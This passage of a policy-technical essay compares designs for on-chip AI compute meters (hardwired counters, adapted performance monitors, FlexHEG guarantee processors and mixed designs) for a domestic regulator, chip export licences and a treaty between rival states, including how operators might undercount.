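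Otherwise, the repair has to wait for the next chip. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last about three years, or that companies upgrade every two, and see this turnover as a way to retire vulnerable designs. That is optimistic for a meter, because older chips keep working after their first owner replaces them, and a chip that undercounts would be worth more to someone with work to hide.

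A firmware fault can disappear within weeks if operators install the patch. In Weaver and colleagues' study, Linux's general-purpose event for counting branches gave wrong values on AMD processors, and their correction went into a later version of Linux. But many of the hardware faults in the study would have needed a redesigned monitor.

But any patch can introduce a fault, as NVIDIA's accidental release of an unrestricted driver for its mining-limited card showed. A manufacturer should therefore repeat the proof for each firmware release, and the recipient should repeat the calibration on a sample of chips before accepting readings from that release. If a release is found to be faulty, the recipient can use the firmware versions in past attestations to identify which chips' totals to discard, and for which months.

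## Weighing flexibility and picking a design

If a meter's maker can repair it with an update, anyone else who controls the updates can also alter it. A mistake in a hardwired counter, however, lasts as long as the chip.

### What a fixed counter can't follow

The H100 does floating-point arithmetic in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and the newer Blackwell chips add a 4-bit one. Suppose engineers built a meter when only FP16 mattered and fixed its conversion at the H100's FP16 figure of 540,672 FLOP per busy cycle. The table shows what the meter would report if developers did the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in shorter formats. The last row assumes a later chip that reuses the meter and does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit.

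| Format | Busy cycles across all chips | Meter's reading (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 1.1 × 10^19 | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| 4-bit | 0.55 × 10^19 | 0.3 × 10^25 |

The work exceeds the EU's threshold in every row, but only the first reading shows it.

Designers who knew about FP8 would give it its own weight, so the harder cases are those they don't foresee. New formats mostly arrive with new chips, because fast arithmetic in a new format needs new multipliers, and designers can add a counter at the same time. The greater risk comes from circuits already on the chip that seemed irrelevant to AI training. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit integers. If developers learned to train mostly in integers, a meter wired only to the floating-point modes would record almost nothing, and no update could fix it. A meter would also miss work if engineers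 copied it into a new chip without adding a tap for a new kind of execution unit.

The rule for counting operations can also change. If a regulator decided that an 8-bit operation should count half as much as a 16-bit one, a meter that keeps a single total with fixed weights couldn't apply the new rule.

Correcting a hardwired counter takes years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding new governance hardware to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Replacing a flawed counter would take about as long, 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, and a developer could use the arithmetic it misses throughout that time.

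### The case for programmable hardware

That delay is one reason some researchers want hardware that can enforce rules nobody has written yet. They call their proposal the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), calls for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware".

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in more detail. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a smaller chip called the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read all the data and instructions that go in and out. It can sign claims about the work and, if its firmware contains a set of rules, block work that breaks them. If someone tries to open the enclosure,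 the device wipes its private keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

Rival states need evidence of each other's compliance, but they won't open their data centres to one another, and there is no inspector that all the major powers would trust. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to serve as that inspector, with a published design that anyone can audit. They call the risks it would address speculative to various degrees, so they want governments to be able to revise the rules as they learn more.

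A FLOP limit is only one of the rules under consideration. Others would require a safety test during large training runs or restrict a finished model to approved machines. A programmable processor also has a privacy advantage over an ordinary meter. It could combine counts from many chips into a signed claim that a model's training took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

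Changing the threshold doesn't require flexibility. Flexibility matters when a rule needs information that the total doesn't contain, and Ansari gives reasons to expect such rules. Developers can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and training totals don't include that computation. They can also transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one whose own training stays below the threshold.

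FlexHEG is far from ready. The memo's goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures power from outside the chip, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the full architecture or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules.

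### Who controls the updates

Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules. It could be the chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between. To keep every device current, the guarantee processor could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if one doesn't arrive. Petrie and Aarne add that the processor should accept an update only if enough members of a pre-arranged group have authorised it.

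Seven states might agree, for instance, that any five of them can approve an update. Five states could then impose a rule on the other two. Worse, any three could stop all the chips by refusing to sign the quarterly update. Petrie and Aarne would allow different kinds of update to need different approvals, so a routine security patch might need only two signatures. But then a government that couldn't gather five signatures would have a reason to disguise a new rule as a security patch. Petrie and Aarne also allow for updates that change the approval rules, so five states could vote to lower the threshold to four.

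Chip owners have a related fear that a guarantee processor accepted for a FLOP limit could later be used for other restrictions. The processor can monitor everything entering and leaving the chips, so if the controlling states agreed to use it to restrict where the chips run or which models they may train, no technical barrier would stop them. Petrie and colleagues concede, according to Ansari, that fully automatic checking on the device, as originally envisioned, is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

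Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification can leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. So they would limit it to work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which would leave most companies and universities alone. They are also wary of any mechanism that can both check and punish, and suggest that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action. They list FlexHEG among the devices that could monitor traffic between chips, but would vet and constrain such devices extensively.

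A meter that reports a few totals addresses most of these concerns by default. It can't read a model or block a program, and an outsider has much less to check. But a treaty requiring a safety test during training would need different hardware.

### Raw counts in silicon, weights in firmware

A mixed design hardwires the part of the meter that a dishonest party would most want to change and leaves the rest adjustable. The silicon keeps a separate raw total of busy cycles for each number format and each kind of execution unit. Firmware holds the weights for combining those totals into one figure and the rules for reporting it. The chip's attestation includes the weights.

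Designers should give every possible value of the format signal its own total, including values that no format uses yet. A three-bit signal would need eight totals instead of one, but a format added later by a firmware change would then at least be counted separately. Integer work should also have a total, even if the present rule ignores it. The extra storage is tiny compared with the rest of the chip.

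The weighted figure is the sum of each raw total times its weight. Take an H100 whose tensor cores are busy for 40% of a month at their top clock speed. They spend 4 × 10^14 cycles on FP16 and 1.5 × 10^15 on FP8:

(4 × 10^14 × 540,672) + (1.5 × 10^15 × 1,081,344) = 1.84 × 10^21 FLOP

Now someone who controls the firmware cuts the FP8 weight to a quarter of its proper value:

(4 × 10^14 × 540,672) + (1.5 × 10^15 × 270,336) = 0.62 × 10^21 FLOP

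With the false weight, the chip reports a third of its real work, although every hardware counter is correct. Attestation would expose the weight if an operator installed it, but not if the holder of the signing key did.

Publishing the raw totals keeps a lowered weight from hiding chip use, because the recipient can multiply the totals by the weights. This works only if the raw totals reach the signing block through wires that firmware can't redirect. Otherwise, the firmware that holds the weights could falsify the totals too. Including opening and closing totals in each record also stops anyone from lowering a weight for a week and restoring it before the report.

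For a meter that only reports, this removes most of the need for flexible firmware. The regulator can publish the weights in a table and apply them itself, so it can change a rule without updating any chip and can recalculate old records. The weights have to be on the chip only when the chip must act on the result, as with a usage allowance, or when the raw totals are too sensitive to publish.

An allowance is harder to protect. With the false weight above, a licence for 1.84 × 10^21 FLOP would last almost three times as long as it should, and this would show in the raw totals only after the work was done. A false weight could also be too high and use up a customer's allowance early. Designers can limit overuse with a second allowance, fixed in silicon and counted in busy cycles. For this licence it could be 3.4 × 10^15 cycles, enough to do the licensed work entirely in FP16. Someone who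 ran FP8 throughout and set its weight to zero would then get at most twice the licensed work.

Raw totals can also reveal things a rival would like to know about a company's methods, such as how much of a training run used 4-bit arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to protect detailed workload logs, and both would also work for raw totals. The company could keep the totals on its own premises and open them only after an incident, or the regulator could receive them after a delay. If the chip signed a hash of its raw totals every month, the company could not rewrite them in the meantime, though a false weight would go unnoticed until the totals were disclosed.

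### Ansari's three architectures

Ansari's comparison, published in April 2026, sorts the proposals for on-chip metering into three architectures.

| Architecture | Strength, according to Ansari | Weakness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| A. Thousands of small security blocks, as in Petrie's off-switch | Redundancy | The blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them |
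| B. A guarantee processor in an enclosure, as in FlexHEG | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, and nobody has published the performance cost of passing all the chip's traffic through it |
| C. Existing performance counters, adapted | Lowest cost | Weakest against an adversary |

Ansari would have regulators start with C at home and move to B later for international verification.

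The claim that adapted counters cost least holds for chips already in data centres, because any other method would need new hardware. The claim is much weaker for new chips, where a set of hardwired counters would take up about 0.01% of the transistors. Adapted monitors also need their firmware rechecked with every release. Ansari acknowledges that the paper doesn't cover die area, power or manufacturing complexity, so it doesn't establish which design is cheapest over a chip's life.

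Adapted counters are the weakest option if nobody locks them. A locked monitor would be stronger than Ansari's description suggests, though nobody has yet shown one publicly. Its main remaining weakness is the key that signs its firmware. A guarantee processor also has updatable firmware, but its enclosure, open design and need for several signatures protect it better. A manufacturer could require several signatures for a locked monitor's firmware too.

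Architecture B can inherit C's weakness. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters as a possible source of information for the guarantee processor, and a secure processor that reads a false counter will sign a false total. They would avoid this by having the developer declare each calculation and the processor redo a random part of it. For Blackwell, they want a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 processor blocks, which takes about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. This requires a lot of hardware to get a result that a tap on the multipliers gives directly, but nobody has to trust the chip's own circuits.

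The comparison leaves out a hardwired counter that only reports use and can't stop the chip. Architecture A also has fixed circuits, but they serve as an off-switch rather than a meter.

The recommended sequence is sound. Ansari also finds that domestic regulation can function with existing tools, such as cloud billing records and identity checks on customers, so adapted counters would go first to the regulators who need them least. But starting there would let regulators gain experience while mistakes do little harm.

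The three cases below compare an adapted design (a locked monitor), a hardwired design with fixed weights and a mixed design. The scores are rough judgements from 3 (the criterion causes no difficulty for that use) to 0 (the criterion rules the design out). A high verification score means that verification takes little effort. Adding the scores up would be a mistake because a single 0 is enough to reject a design.

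### A cloud company reporting to its own regulator

A cloud company rents out H100s that it already owns, and its national regulator wants to know which customers' training runs pass 10^25 FLOP. The company usually gains nothing by hiding a customer's work. Petrie and Aarne think limited security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a major effort to attack the mechanism would be hard to hide.

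The regulator should start with the company's bills. No H100 can do much more than 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, its FP8 peak. A company that rents 3,000 of them for 16 days can therefore have done at most about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator can clear it without a meter. For 20,000 chips over the same period, the ceiling is 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual total could be above or below the threshold, so a count from the chips is useful.

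| Design | Die area | Verification effort | Flexibility | Resistance to reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hardwired | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The mixed design scores best, but none of the company's chips have it, so the regulator should ask for a locked monitor now. The monitor's likely errors are well within the European Commission's margin, and the operator has little reason to attack it. The regulator should also ask chipmakers to include raw totals for each format in their next generation of chips, where they would cost almost nothing.

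Several conditions would reverse the choice. If the company trains its own models close to the threshold, it has a motive to undercount, and the regulator would need to check the readings against power use or send inspectors. A fee per FLOP would give every customer the same motive. If the chipmaker won't write the firmware, the regulator would have to rely on audits of bills and ordinary monitoring data.

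No choice of meter helps if a customer divides a training run among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis according to which a developer could have hidden the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate runs of 10^22. The regulator would have to combine the providers' records to detect this.

### A licence on exported chips

Here the buyer holds the chip, possibly in a country where the exporter's courts have no power. The meter must also be able to stop the chip, so reporting the count afterward is not enough.

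Petrie's firmware licence counts clock cycles, which are the same in any number format. A hardwired counter's main disadvantage, its inflexibility, therefore matters very little.

| Design | Die area | Verification effort | Flexibility | Resistance to reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hardwired | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The adapted and mixed designs both depend on firmware to stop the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on signed firmware is to replace the firmware and disturb the voltage while the chip checks the signature. Repeating important checks can help protect against this, and an attacker would need special equipment on every chip. But a smuggler with a few hundred valuable chips might still find the attack worthwhile.

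The security blocks of Petrie's off-switch should resist this better, but they score only 2 for resistance because nobody has built and attacked one. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and leaks through power use. Doubling the blocks' size would bring 10,000 of them to 1% of an H100's transistors, which is still acceptable for a chip that an exporter couldn't otherwise sell.

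Hardwired blocks that count their own operations are therefore the better choice for new export chips. They also protect buyers, because the issuer can't change a weight later and make the allowance run out faster. Until such chips exist, the manufacturer can install Petrie's licensing firmware before it ships each chip. This mostly won't work for chips that have already shipped, because their owners have no reason to install an update that limits the chips.

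A licence that treats some work differently would change the decision. For example, a cycle count couldn't enforce a licence that allowed unlimited use of finished models but only a fixed amount of training, so the chip would need a mixed design or a guarantee processor. Firmware alone would be enough if the buyers were large cloud companies that accept inspections. A serious fault in early security blocks would also favour firmware, because a manufacturer can't patch a circuit that shuts down paying customers by mistake. Exporters could limit the harm from such a fault by slowing chips without a valid licence to 1% of their performance instead of stopping them, an approach Ansari attributes to RAND. An H100 would still manage about 10 TFLOP/s in FP16, which is enough for its owner to diagnose the problem but too slow to train a large model.

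### A treaty between rival states

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how much compute each may use to train a model. Each has chipmakers under its jurisdiction, laboratories that can open a chip, and strong reasons to cheat.

| Design | Die area | Verification effort | Flexibility | Resistance to reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hardwired | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
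| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A locked monitor is unsuitable because one signed update from the rival's chipmaker could reopen the counters. Of the other two designs, the mixed one suits a ten-year treaty better, because number formats could change several times in that period and a single total with fixed weights would go out of date. The mixed design can keep up if its raw totals go straight to the signing block and both governments apply weights from a table written into the treaty. Different chips do different amounts of work per busy cycle, so the table needs an entry for each chip model. O'Gara and colleagues likewise say that governance mechanisms should adapt to different chip designs and cluster layouts.

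Nation-states could still edit circuits on individual chips, but Ansari considers editing thousands economically implausible. The more serious danger is a change that affects a whole production run, so both sides would need to inspect finished chips.

The mixed meter can't be the only evidence. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a project begun in January 2027 would not displace older chips until between late 2030 and late 2034. Baker and colleagues also point out that a state may not trust on-chip features in a chip its rival made, and that insecure chips may need replacing. They describe devices outside the chip that states could add to existing machines, such as network taps and power sensors. They expect both approaches to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress, and would add staff interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work.

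An early treaty would have to rely on such outside measures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that could work within a few years if states made a serious effort. It combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that can run computations without exposing private data. Mixed meters could be added as new chips arrive. Neither kind of hardware would count chips that a state hides in an undeclared building, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task.

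Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages to lie in international governance, and Ansari also prefers an enclosed guarantee processor for this case. They would be right if the treaty covered more than quantities, because a guarantee processor might show that a developer ran a required safety test or left out a banned training method, which a counter can't do. If the treaty limited only FLOP, a rival would have much less to fear from the mixed meter, which can't read or stop the work. For a short treaty between states with the same few chip models, a hardwired counter with fixed weights would be enough. If either state refused to let the other examine its chips, no meter inside them would be credible, and the states would have to rely on measurements from outside the chips.
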